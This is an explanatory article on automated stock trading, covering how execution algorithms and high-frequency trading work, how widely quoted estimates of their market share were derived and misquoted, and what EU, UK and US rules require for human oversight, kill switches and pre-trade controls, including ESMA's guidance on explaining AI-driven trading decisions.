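# Automated stock trading: how much runs without human oversight, and what machines that understand language would add

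## What is automated when a computer buys a share?

Automated stock trading is the use of computer programs to choose, place or carry out orders to buy and sell shares. Some programs split one large purchase into small pieces over an afternoon. Others choose which shares to trade, and others offer prices to anyone who wants to trade, changing them many times a second. Brokers used to look for buyers and sellers by hand for large investors, and now offer them software to do this. Because the term covers all these uses, the claim that "computers do the trading" could mean that a person chose a share and a program bought it, or that no person chose anything.

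### One purchase, step by step

Suppose that a pension fund wants 7,000 shares in Brackwell Pumps, an invented maker of industrial pumps whose shares trade at about $41. The purchase comes to $287,000. That is the average size of the orders that Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, studied with records from a large US broker. Between 2012 and 2016, 961 institutions sent 2.3 million such orders to four of the broker's standard algorithms, and the records show every step the algorithms took, including the attempts that failed. The data are old by now and come from a single firm, but many brokers sell the same types of algorithm. (The average also hides a skew, since the median order was only $17,000.)

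A portfolio manager at the fund decides to buy. She enters the order in an order management system, which tracks the fund's holdings and cash and checks the order against internal and legal rules. If another portfolio in the same firm is selling Brackwell, the firm may match the two orders internally, under strict conditions, and send only the remainder to the market. The trading desk then passes the order to a broker through a second program, the execution management system. The fund's trader picks one of the broker's algorithms and can cap the price it pays or its share of the trading in Brackwell. Traders call the resulting instruction the parent order.

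If the fund tried to buy all 7,000 shares at once, it would push up the price. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell a share, sorted by price. Suppose the highest bid for Brackwell is $40.99 and the lowest offer is $41.01, which makes the gap between them, called the spread, two cents. There might be 300 shares for sale at $41.01, 500 at $41.02 and 800 at $41.03. An order for 7,000 would use up those 1,600 shares and then move on to any higher-priced offers. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far, and Brackwell does not have enough of it at this moment for the fund's order.

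Many of the standing offers come from market makers. EU law, as published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), defines a market maker as someone continuously willing to buy and sell with their own capital at prices they set. A market maker hopes to earn the spread repeatedly, but loses money when the other trader knows something the quoted price does not yet reflect.

The broker's program is an execution algorithm, which means it carries out a purchase or sale that somebody has already decided on. It does this by sending out small orders, called child orders. For each one, it sets the price, the size, the expiry time, and whether other traders can see it. One common type of execution algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price. It buys more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, so that the fund pays roughly what everyone else paid over the same period.

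The average parent order in Beason and Wahal's records ran for 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 found a counterparty. Under 0.4 percent of child orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. Most were limit orders, which name the worst acceptable price and so may never trade. The algorithms alternated between waiting and paying the other side's price. Because they withdrew unsuccessful orders and tried again, the child orders of an average parent added up to $918,000, more than three times what the institution had asked for. Only $165,000 worth of shares changed hands, so many parent orders ended unfinished.

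Each child order must also be sent to a trading venue. Over 77 percent went to venues that display their orders, mainly the public exchanges, and the rest went to dark pools, private venues that keep waiting orders hidden. At an exchange, a program called the matching engine pairs the child order with a standing offer, usually taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the offer that has waited longest. The fund then receives a report of the trade, and its order management system divides the shares among its accounts. Beason and Wahal put the average cost of executing a parent order at 7.33 basis points (hundredths of a percent), relative to the midpoint of the spread when the order began. For the Brackwell purchase, that would be about $210.

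A private investor's order goes through fewer steps and usually doesn't need to be split into smaller orders. The staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describe three steps: the investor places the order with a broker, the broker routes it to an exchange, an alternative venue or an off-exchange market maker, and that venue executes it.

### Four kinds of automation

In the Brackwell purchase, a person chose the share and the amount, and software did nearly everything after that. This is automation of execution, which produces the hundreds of small orders that make up an ordinary pension fund's trade.

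A decision algorithm does the portfolio manager's job of choosing what to buy or sell. It may be a simple rule, such as selling shares and buying bonds whenever shares exceed 60 percent of a portfolio, or a statistical model that ranks thousands of companies every night. Decision algorithms often pass their choices to execution algorithms, but a manager can also read the model's ranking and phone a broker.

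The seller of those 300 shares at $41.01 may well have been a program too. High-frequency trading (HFT) is very fast automated trading for a firm's own account, with many orders and very short holding periods. One of its main uses is market making, in which a program keeps a bid and an offer in the order book and revises both as orders arrive. Nobody at such a firm decides to sell Brackwell to a pension fund. The SEC's *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2014) treats HFT as a large subset of automated trading, separate from the algorithms institutions use to carry out their orders. The two can look alike in the order book, because an execution algorithm that leaves an order at the bid also gives other people something to trade against. Beason and Wahal call this liquidity almost incidental. The fund wants to own the shares and is only trying to avoid paying the spread, whereas a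 market maker wants to sell them again.

The remaining programs are the routers that pick a venue and the engines that match orders. They don't estimate what a share is worth, but they handle practically every order on an electronic exchange, including those that people type into their phones. If routing and matching count as automation, then almost all trading is automated.

### What the law counts

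From here on, algorithmic trading means trading in which a computer program sets at least one feature of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, price or size, or how to manage it after submission. This follows Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, as ESMA reproduces it. The article adds that this happens "with limited or no human intervention". It excludes systems that only route orders to venues, process them without setting any of their features, confirm them, or handle the paperwork after the trade.

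A trading system can meet the condition of "limited or no human intervention" even if people supervise it. A companion EU regulation defines the phrase, and the UK has kept that provision, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* sets out. A system qualifies if it makes decisions, according to pre-determined parameters, at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *algorithmic trading* lists limited or no human intervention separately from the setting of parameters, but under Article 18 a system that meets one condition will nearly always meet the other.

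Some firms might still argue that a trader who must approve each order takes them outside the definition. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects the argument. Approval does not undo the fact that a program determined the price or the quantity, and trading escapes the definition only if a person determines every parameter. The briefing is guidance and does not bind anyone, but it helps with the borderline cases:

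- Slicing a large order into smaller ones counts as algorithmic trading if a program does it.
- A simple router does not count. A "smart" router does, if it sets anything about the order besides the venue.
- A tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

Under these rules, whether a trade counts as algorithmic depends on whether a person or a program sets the terms of the order, and hardly at all on which of them chose the share. A manager who spends six months studying Brackwell and then buys through an execution algorithm has engaged in algorithmic trading, while a manager who buys whatever a program flags has not, as long as she sets the terms of each order herself.

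The directive's requirements for HFT are stricter. Under Article 4(1)(40), HFT must combine infrastructure that minimises delay, such as computers placed in or near the exchange's data centre; a system that initiates, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention for individual trades; and a high rate of messages (orders, quotes and cancellations) during the day.

The definition is less settled in the United States. A 2018 act required the SEC's staff to report to Congress on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading, but their report (SEC staff, 2020) declined to adopt a single definition of the term. American estimates of how much trading is algorithmic therefore depend on what each researcher chose to count.

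Under all of these definitions, an automated system can still be supervised. Human oversight means a person's power and practical ability to approve, watch, correct or stop what a trading system does, and the pension fund keeps a fair amount of it. Its trader can follow the child orders on a screen and cancel the parent. Institutions in Beason and Wahal's records made significant use of price and volume limits and often cancelled orders before the algorithm had finished. But no one at the fund approved any of the 126 child orders, and at that pace no one sensibly could. Even the definition of HFT rules out human intervention only in individual trades, so it covers a system that someone watches all day, ready to switch it off, as well as one that no one is watching.

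### The information chain

An execution algorithm needs only prices, volumes and a clock. Nothing in the purchase so far has required a program to understand why Brackwell is worth $41. Tracing how a piece of bad news reaches the share price helps show what else a machine could use.

Brackwell's largest customer, which brings in 30 percent of its sales, tells the company that it will not renew its contract. Some weeks later Brackwell publishes its quarterly filing. In one sentence on page 87, in a note on the concentration of sales, the company discloses that a customer accounting for 30 percent of revenue has elected not to extend its supply agreement beyond March. The next morning a reporter at a news agency finds the sentence and writes 300 words about it. The headline "Brackwell Pumps loses biggest customer" then appears on trading screens. Traders sell, and by noon the price has fallen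 from $41 to $36.

The information chain is this path from an event, through documents, news and other people's orders, to the price. "Further up" the chain means nearer the event. A program has to work out very different things at each stage before it can act.

| Stage | What there is to go on | What a program must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Scattered traces, such as the customer's job adverts for engineers to build its own pumps | Connect facts about different companies and infer something that no document states |
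| The filing | One dry sentence on page 87 | Find it, notice that it is new since the last filing, and work out what it does to sales after March |
| The news report | 300 words of ordinary prose | Identify the company, tell bad news from good, and judge how bad |
| The headline | Five words | Match the name and recognise "loses" as negative |
| Other traders' orders | A growing pile of offers to sell | Count and compare orders; no language needed |
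| The price | A fall from $41 to $36 | Compare two numbers |

Real news often skips stages. A company may announce a lost contract in its own press release, and many price movements have no document behind them. But where the chain does apply, a seller who acts at an earlier stage gets a better price. An owner of Brackwell who sells on the filing gets about $41 a share, and one who waits for the price to fall gets $36. Acting earlier also raises the chance of a mistake. For example, the lost contract may have barely made a profit, or page 90 may mention a new customer of the same size. A program that matches words in headlines will miss both facts. A program that reads the filing could catch them, or could misread the note and sell shares in a healthy company before anyone else sees a reason to.

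The evidence in Beason and Wahal is most direct for the stage of other traders' orders. Quotes moved by an average of 2.03 basis points in the ten seconds after an algorithm sent a child order at the other side's price, and by 0.84 basis points when the order only joined the queue and might never trade. Some of that movement may come from other child orders of the same parent arriving in the same few seconds. Still, it fits the idea that market participants treat an order as information without knowing the reason behind it.

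If the pension fund's order is running on the morning of the headline, the execution algorithm receives data showing falling prices and a growing supply of sellers, which are excellent conditions for a buyer. The $41.50 price ceiling does not stop it, because that limit only protects the fund against paying too much based on Brackwell's value before the news. The algorithm keeps buying until it has its 7,000 shares, unless someone at the desk reads the news and cancels the order.

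## How much stock trading is automated?

If the 300 Brackwell shares at $41.01 came from a market maker's program, programs set the terms on both sides of the pension fund's first purchase. If a retired engineer sold them on his phone, a program set the terms on only the buyer's side. A statistician could count that second trade as automated or half automated, or leave it out if she is counting only high-frequency trading.

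Choices like this explain much of the difference between published estimates. The usual estimate for the United States is that HFT makes up about half of share volume. That is plausible, but it rests largely on estimates that research firms sold between 2009 and 2012. The European Union has better evidence because HFT was actually measured there, though that measurement is also more than a decade old.

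### One day of trading, counted several ways

Suppose 100 million shares change hands in a hypothetical market in one day. Each share traded has a buyer and a seller, so there are 200 million share-sides to assign.

| Who was on that side | Share-sides | Who or what chose the shares | Who or what set the terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFT firms | 80 million | A program | A program |
| Execution algorithms working for funds whose models pick the shares | 20 million | A program | A program |
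| Execution algorithms working for funds whose managers pick the shares | 50 million | A person | A program |
| Retail customers | 40 million | A person | A person |
| Manual traders | 10 million | A person | A person |

HFT firms hold 80 million of the 200 million sides, or 40 percent, but they take part in far more than 40 percent of the trading. Suppose HFT firms trade 10 million shares with each other. Those trades account for 20 million of their 80 million sides. The other 60 million sides are in trades with someone who is not an HFT firm, which adds 60 million shares. HFT firms therefore take part in trading 70 million of the 100 million shares, or 70 percent.

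If *s* is the HFT firms' share of sides, and *b* is the share of volume with an HFT firm at both ends, then HFT firms take part in 2*s* − *b* of the volume. Here that is 80 − 10 = 70 percent. With the same 40 percent of sides, they could take part in as little as 40 percent of the volume (if they traded only with each other) or as much as 80 percent (if they never did).

Programs chose the investment for 100 million sides, or 50 percent, and placed the order for 150 million, or 75 percent.

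To compare the HFT industry's business with everyone else's, one needs the 40 percent. A regulator who wants to know how much trading would feel a new rule for HFT firms needs the 70 percent. The 50 percent is the figure for how often a program decides what to buy or sell, and the 75 percent comes closest to the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, under which a program need only set one feature of the order. (A retail customer who lets an AI agent place orders would move from the people's rows to the programs'.)

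None of these percentages measures how much trading runs without human oversight. HFT firms would hold 40 percent of the sides whether or not anyone was watching their systems. The rows for people don't measure oversight either, because a retail customer can type in a limit order by hand and then leave it unwatched for a week.

### Where the American figures come from

Three research firms published the early estimates. In February 2009, Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) put high-frequency trading firms at more than 60 percent of average daily volume in US shares. In July, a commentary by a writer at TABB Group gave a figure of 73 percent. The press article *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reported it as "as much as 73 per cent" of daily volume, up from 30 percent in 2005. TABB soon lowered the estimate to 70 percent in a longer report, according to Global Custodian's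 *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*. Celent estimated 42 percent for the last quarter of 2009 and expected 54 percent a year later.

TABB's and Celent's estimates for the same market in the same year differ by 28 percentage points. Celent based its estimate on assumptions about how many hedge funds, trading firms and electronic market makers would adopt strategies that depend on speed. Global Custodian describes TABB's figure as the proportion of volume and trades that "involve" high-frequency strategies. If "involve" means that an HFT firm was on at least one side, the two estimates may hardly conflict, because in the invented market above HFT firms make up 40 percent of sides but take part in 70 percent of trades. One word in a trade publication is weak evidence for this reading, though, and the consultancies may have counted different firms.

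The 73 percent figure has stayed in circulation much longer than TABB's correction. By July 2010 Wikipedia was attributing it to Aite, according to Skinner (2010), a finance blogger who called it wrong and preferred the 60 percent that Reuters was reporting. The encyclopedia-style entry *high frequency trading* on doc.surf still dates the figure to 2009 but describes it as 73 percent of "order volume", which changes the meaning considerably because HFT firms send far more orders than they complete.

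Other pages omit the year. A web page titled *algorithmic and high frequency trading* states that automated systems "now" account for approximately 60 to 73 percent of US share trading. It credits the range to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and mentions an SEC report of April 2026, yet it also lists Gary Gensler as chairman of the SEC, a post he left in January 2025. The ends of the range match Aite's figure and TABB's uncorrected one, which were estimates of HFT, not of automated trading in general. A reader who takes the page at face value would therefore mistake a 17-year-old estimate of HFT for a current estimate of all automated trading.

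Official documents relied on the same few estimates. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) stated that estimates of HFT "vary widely" but are typically 50 percent of volume or higher. A footnote cites two 2009 press articles as the basis, one from Reuters that gave 60 percent and one from the *Wall Street Journal* that gave "more than half".

The SEC listed traits that people often attribute to HFT firms but set no thresholds, so two analysts with the same data could classify firms differently. It suggested that the lack of a clear definition might help explain why the estimates varied so much, and its staff's 2020 report did not define the term either.

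Another common figure is 55 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, an April 2016 briefing for members of Congress, gave HFT's current share as roughly 55 percent of US share volume and about 40 percent in Europe, but those estimates were at least four years old. The briefing cites a January 2015 working paper from the SEC's economics division. An earlier version of that paper, *High-Frequency Trading Synchronizes Prices in Financial Markets* (Gerig, 2012), has the same two percentages and attributes them in an endnote to research firms that sell estimates to subscribers and to two press articles from early 2012.

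Gerig had direct evidence on HFT from Nasdaq, which gave him records identifying HFT firms' trades in 120 stocks during one week of February 2010. He used them to show that HFT makes the prices of related shares move together within seconds, and he found that the HFT share of volume differed widely between stocks. But the 55 percent for the whole market does not come from those records. His chart of HFT's growth also uses TABB's estimates. In the chart, American trading is measured by number of shares and European trading by value, which matters if HFT firms favour low-priced or high-priced stocks.

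A Congressional Research Service briefing also turns a participation figure into a market share. It cites a study by the US futures regulator of trading between October 2012 and October 2014, which found automated systems on at least one side of nearly 80 percent of the volume in foreign exchange futures and 62 percent in equity futures. The briefing's summary says that HFT has grown to roughly 80 percent of foreign exchange futures volume, which replaces automated systems with HFT and omits "at least one side". By the rule above, systems that take part in 80 percent of the volume hold between 40 and 80 percent of the sides. For equity futures, the range is 31 to 62 percent.

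Bloomberg's column *The Stock Market Is a Lot Like Bitcoin* (2018) put HFT at nearly half of trading, down from its peak in 2009. "About half" has been the standard answer since the SEC's release. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because writers who take their figures from the same few firms will agree even if those firms are wrong.

### How much institutions hand to algorithms

A more recent number covers a different group, traders at institutions that invest money, such as the pension fund buying Brackwell. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* draws on interviews with 253 of these traders in North America between January and June 2025. Nearly 40 percent of their trading goes through algorithms, and they expect the share to grow.

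That is 40 percent of the institutions' own trading, not of the market. In the invented market, the equivalent share would be 70 million out of 80 million sides, or 88 percent, if all the manual traders work for institutions. The example is therefore much more automated than the desks that Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed. Algorithms may also execute some of the remaining 60 percent, because a fund may phone an order through to a broker's trading desk, which may then use the broker's own algorithm to execute it. The survey covers what the fund's trader does with the order, and the trader may not see what happens to it afterwards.

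The survey also found that 36 percent of desks now use an "algo wheel", a program that distributes orders among brokers' algorithms according to preset rules. That share rose four percentage points in a year. The fund's trader picked the algorithm in the Brackwell purchase, but at a desk with a wheel, a program can make that choice too.

If HFT firms hold half of all sides in the United States, a rough total can be worked out. Programs would set the terms on 50 percent of sides if everyone else were a retail customer, and on 70 percent if everyone else were an institution that sent 40 percent of its trading through algorithms. The true share should lie between the two, or somewhat higher if brokers' desks pass much of the remaining institutional flow to their own algorithms. But if the figure of one half measures the share of trades with an HFT firm on at least one side, HFT firms could hold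 as little as a quarter of the sides, and the range would drop to between 25 and 55 percent.

### What ESMA measured in May 2013

*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) draws on records of orders, which the consultancies' readers did not have. The researchers worked at ESMA, which collected the data on 100 stocks from nine EU countries for May 2013. They measured HFT in two ways.

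One method was to list the firms whose main business is HFT and count all of their trading, but no one else's. The other was to use the lifetime of a firm's orders, meaning the time before it changes or cancels them, regardless of what the firm calls itself. If a firm was quick enough in a given stock, all its trading in that stock counted as HFT.

| What counts as HFT | Share of orders | Share of trades | Share of value |
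|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from firms on the HFT list | 58% | 30% | 24% |
| Everything that passes the lifetime test | 76% | 49% | 43% |
| Part of the lifetime figure due to listed HFT firms | 55% | 25% | 19% |
| Part due to investment banks | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Part due to other firms | 1% | 2% | 2% |

(The parts do not always add up to the total, because of rounding.)

The gap between 24 and 43 percent of value comes almost entirely from investment banks, many of which run fast trading for their own account alongside slower trading for customers. These banks are not on the list of HFT firms. But if a bank has enough fast orders in a stock, the lifetime method counts all its trading in that stock as HFT, including orders it executes for customers such as pension funds. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treat the list as a lower bound and the lifetime method as a likely upper bound.

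Neither bound is strict. The list-based figure includes any slow trading by HFT firms, and it can miss a firm that reaches the exchange through another member's connection. The lifetime-based figure excludes trades by HFT firms on the list in stocks where those firms were not especially fast, which make up 5 percentage points of the value traded.

Speed alone does not separate the groups cleanly either. HFT firms changed or cancelled 40 percent of their orders within 0.2 seconds, while investment banks took up to five seconds to do the same. Yet the fastest quarter of the banks could change an order more quickly than the typical HFT firm. Bouveret and colleagues also saw problems with other tests. Counting every firm with computers next to the exchange as HFT would include brokers who trade only for clients. Looking for firms that end the day holding no shares finds market makers but can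 miss other HFT strategies, and share records don't show whether a firm has offset its position with futures.

Some of the larger figures in circulation are shares of orders, which the table lists in a separate column. Firms on the HFT list sent 58 percent of orders but did only 24 percent of the trading by value, because a program that keeps revising its quotes sends many orders for each one that trades. WatersTechnology's headline *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* is accurate for the lifetime method, but that share of orders is about three times HFT's share of trading value under the list method. Execution algorithms also send many orders, such as the 126 child orders behind an average institutional purchase, so the share of all orders sent by programs of any kind must have been higher than the 58 percent from listed HFT firms.

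Some in the industry doubted that a result so sensitive to its method was useful. According to WatersTechnology, Christian Voigt, an adviser at the trading software company Fidessa, pointed out that the study used neither of the two definitions of HFT that ESMA was then proposing for EU law, and wondered whether its assumptions were driving the findings. To a large extent they were, but the study shows by how much. Readers who would include fast trading by banks can start from the higher figure, and those interested in specialist firms can use the lower one. The American estimates of 42 and 73 percent have no such breakdown.

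These figures are averages. HFT's share varied widely between trading venues and was higher for the stocks of larger companies.

These percentages are also now quoted without their date. *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an undated WatersTechnology article, puts HFT "now" at just over half of US volume and 24 to 43 percent in Europe. The European figures are clearly those of May 2013, so the US figure may also be old, although it may well still be roughly right.

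European trading has since changed. In a call for evidence on the structure of share trading, ESMA (2026) found that continuous trading on venues that display their orders declined between 2022 and 2025. Closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and trading against banks' and dealers' own accounts replaced it. An auction collects orders for a while and then matches them at a single price, so traders gain less from being a fraction of a second faster. HFT's share of total trading may have fallen as a result, or HFT firms may have adapted and kept their share. The mix of trading methods alone doesn't show which happened.

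### "Only 10 percent" of trading is deliberate

A very low figure for human judgement also circulates widely. *Spotlight on role of automated trading amid Wall Street swoon* (Michel, 2018), published during a sharp fall in share prices in December 2018, reported an estimate by Marko Kolanovic, an analyst at JPMorgan Chase, that only 10 percent of daily trading volume results from "specific deliberation". Readers could easily infer that machines do the other 90 percent without anyone thinking about it.

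Kolanovic had published the estimate a year and a half earlier, in a note to clients, and he had described something narrower. Markets Media's *JPM* (2017) reported in June 2017 that he attributed about 10 percent of volume to "fundamental discretionary traders", investors who study individual companies and decide case by case what to buy. Plenty of deliberate trading falls outside that group. For example, the trustees of a pension fund might debate for three meetings whether to move a tenth of its money into an index fund, which holds every company in a market index. The resulting purchases would involve hundreds of companies but no stock picking.

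In the same note, Kolanovic put passive and quantitative investing at about 60 percent of equity assets, according to the passage reproduced by Zero Hedge, a financial blog. Within months, by February 2018, the Bloomberg column had turned this into 60 percent of trading. A group's share of assets can differ greatly from its share of trading, since an index fund may hold a stock for twenty years while an HFT firm holds it for twenty seconds.

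Michel also cites a TABB estimate that quantitative hedge funds, which trade on computer models, account for 28.7 percent of US volume. Their share overtook that of individual investors in 2017, so individuals were probably not far behind. If HFT made up another half, the three groups would total more than 100 percent, even before counting other funds. Either the categories overlap, or TABB left market makers out of its total. Either way, adding 28.7 percent to the HFT share would not give the automated share of trading.

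The 10 percent figure is one bank analyst's estimate, and it is now more than nine years old. Even if it was right, it could imply little about how much trading is automated. In the invented market, suppose that stock pickers, who study individual companies, held 20 million of the 200 million sides, or 10 percent. People would still have chosen the shares on 100 million sides, because another 80 million would belong to retail customers and to managers who buy whole industries because they expect interest rates to fall. The HFT firms' 80 million sides also make stock pickers look scarcer than they are, since a market maker buys mainly to sell again. Without those sides, the stock pickers' share rises from 10 to 17 percent, and people chose the shares on 83 percent of the remaining sides.

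## How much human oversight is left?

Stock pickers may account for only a tenth of trading, but people are supposed to be watching most of the rest. EU and UK law require firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, and US law requires brokers to screen orders before they reach an exchange. There seem to be no published figures for how much trading each kind of oversight covers, so the share that runs unsupervised is unknown. The rules and regulators' inspections suggest that people mostly set limits in advance and watch totals on a screen, while software checks the individual orders.

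### Four levels of oversight

| Level | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each order before it goes out | A trader checks the order for 7,000 Brackwell shares and sends it to the broker |
| Live monitoring | Watches the trading as it happens and can stop it | The same trader follows the child orders and can cancel what remains |
| Limits and review | Sets limits in advance and examines the results afterwards | A fund lets a model trade all day, provided that no company exceeds 2 percent of the portfolio, and looks at the trades in the evening |
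| Unattended | Nothing, because nobody with the power to stop the system is watching | A program keeps trading after the only person who can switch it off has gone home |

One purchase can involve more than one level of oversight. With an execution algorithm, a person approves the parent order and then only monitors the child orders. At the average pace in Beason and Wahal's records, a child order goes out every 40 seconds. A trader running thirty such purchases at once would see a new child order every 1.3 seconds, which is too fast to approve each one but slow enough to notice a purchase that is going badly. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) describes traders who now act mainly as monitors, as this one would.

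Human oversight at quantitative funds is harder to judge, because practice varies and outsiders rarely see it. Suppose a fund's model produces a list of 400 trades overnight and the manager spends two minutes on it, an average of 0.3 seconds per trade, before pressing "approve". She has formally approved every trade, but in practice she controls the model through the limits she set months ago and the review she does afterwards.

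People at high-frequency trading firms can't approve individual orders, because many orders last only a fraction of a second. Instead, they choose the strategies, set limits and review the trading. They also monitor totals live, such as the firm's holdings, its losses and the number of messages it is sending.

No professional firm plans to leave a system unattended, but one can end up there by accident. Alerts may go to an inbox that no one reads, or the person at the screen may lack the authority to stop anything. Staff can also be present, alarmed and unable to tell which program to switch off, as at Knight Capital in 2012. (A private investor whose trading agent runs overnight has usually left it unattended on purpose.)

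### What the law requires

The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the industry calls RTS 6. The UK has kept its own version.

RTS 6 requires firms to have all their algorithmic trading monitored in real time by the trader in charge of the algorithm and, separately, by risk management or an independent control function. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA interprets independence strictly. It excludes the head of the trading desk, as well as IT departments, which lack the power to challenge a trader.

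The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. An HFT program that revises a quote every 0.2 seconds could make 25 revisions in that time, and someone must then read the alert and decide what to do. At these speeds, live monitoring can shorten an accident but can't prevent it. The regulation also requires firms to test their emergency contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time.

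Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch, an emergency measure that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue to which it is connected. ESMA accepts a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If a faulty program has already bought 500,000 Brackwell shares, the firm still owns them after it presses the switch, and somebody has to work out how to sell them without driving down the price. A market maker that cancels all its quotes also takes away liquidity that other traders were relying on. This is presumably part of why ESMA recommends gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorder.

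Firms must test an algorithm before they deploy it and again after any material change. They check that it works properly with the exchange's systems and stress test their own systems, which should cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. On material changes, ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they replace a data feed, enter a new market, alter the logic of the kill switch or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that after enough small recalibrations, each of which may seem too minor to test, a firm could be running an algorithm that behaves differently from the one it tested.

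The firm assesses its own compliance once a year. ESMA expects it to state, for each article of RTS 6, whether it complies. The risk management function is primarily responsible for the assessment, and senior management must approve the result. A firm that rents its algorithms from a software company has the same duties as one that writes its own, and it must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

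By contrast, the main American rule applies to brokers that have access to an exchange or give their customers access, whether people type the orders or programs send them. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, dates from November 2010 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). It requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The financial controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so an HFT firm that trades through a broker cannot loosen them to gain speed.

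The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, this certification is based on periodic tests of the controls. The rule itself doesn't mention kill switches or algorithm testing. FINRA has published separate guidance on supervising algorithmic strategies, and people who design or significantly modify such strategies at its member firms must register.

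The EU rules specify who must monitor trading and what authority they must have, while the American rule focuses on what brokers must keep out of the market. Brokers can largely choose how to do this, as long as their controls are "reasonably designed".

### The checks an order must pass

People are too slow to judge single orders, so most of the protection against a bad one comes from pre-trade controls, the automatic checks an order must pass before it reaches the market. ESMA expects EU firms to run them on orders of any size, including market makers' quotes, and not to rely only on the exchange's own checks. RTS 6 lists five kinds. A firm may leave out one that serves no purpose for a particular strategy, but it must justify doing so in its yearly self-assessment.

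A price collar blocks orders whose price is too far from a reference price. With Brackwell at $41 and a collar of 5 percent, an order has to fall between $38.95 and $43.05, so the collar rejects an order from a buyer who types $410 by mistake. But a collar fixed around yesterday's price would also stop an owner from selling on the morning of the headline, when the shares are worth about $36. A collar that moves with the latest price would let her sell, but it would also let a runaway program push the price down a little at a time, since each order would be close in price to the one before.

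A maximum order value catches orders worth too much money, and a maximum order volume catches orders for too many shares. If the pension fund's trader types 70,000 instead of 7,000, the order comes to $2.87 million, and a limit of $1 million would stop it. Firms need both limits because share prices vary widely. An order for 7,000 shares is ordinary at $41 a share but would cost $28 million at $4,000 a share.

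Execution algorithms can defeat size limits without anyone intending it. An algorithm would cut the mistaken order for 70,000 shares into hundreds of child orders, each small enough to pass. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the parent order as well as to its children, and to check that the children together don't exceed the parent's size. This check should count the shares already bought plus those still on order, because execution algorithms routinely withdraw and resubmit orders, and adding up every child order would block normal trading.

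A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send. Suppose a market maker's program gets stuck, placing and cancelling the same quote a thousand times a second. Each quote is small and sensibly priced, so it passes the collar and both size limits, but the message limit stops the program. The right setting depends on the strategy, because a rate that would indicate a fault in a pension fund's algorithm may be routine for an HFT firm.

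The repeated execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has been applied. Once the count reaches a set number, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is the only one of the five controls designed to bring a person back into the process. It is meant to stop loops, in which a program finishes its task, doesn't record that it has finished, and starts again.

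How well these controls work depends on who can override them. ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks. A hard block stops any order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't get round it by changing the limit or splitting the order into smaller ones. Changing the limit requires a review that involves risk management and compliance. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it.

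A soft block has a lower threshold and serves as a warning that the trader can override. ESMA recommends requiring an active step first, such as retyping the order, because people soon learn to click away pop-ups. Several soft blocks in a row should also alert the staff who monitor trading. A firm might put a soft block on Brackwell orders above 20,000 shares and a hard block above 50,000. The mistaken order for 70,000 would then be blocked, and a genuine order for 30,000 would be delayed by a few seconds.

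ESMA wrote this guidance because firms' practice was uneven. The sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022 began with an erroneous order at Citigroup. ESMA and the national regulators then examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built these controls into their trading, but firms often differed in how they set and governed them, and their approaches were not always robust.

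Even well-set controls catch only orders that are unusual in some measurable way. The pension fund's orders on the morning of the bad news about Brackwell would pass all five checks, because they are small, close to the market price, sent at a normal pace and within the parent order's total. The mistake is in the reason for buying, which none of the checks covers.

### Explaining an AI system's decisions

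Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA's briefing applies their existing duties to it. ESMA says national regulators should look at how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. An older rule requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA now concludes from this rule that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

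ESMA sets no test for how much explanation is enough. A firm could describe the data it used to train a neural network, the goal it set and the limits on its orders, and still be unable to explain why the network made a particular sale. That description may satisfy a duty of "general understanding", but it would not help a trader who has to decide within a minute whether the network sold for a good reason or because of a fault. Since the briefing is only guidance, a firm could argue that the description is enough.

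ESMA has seen firms use deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". It asks firms to consider the full range of signals such a model might produce when they set the limits in their pre-trade controls. These controls work even if nobody can explain the model, because they act on the orders rather than the reasoning behind them. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to yearly review.

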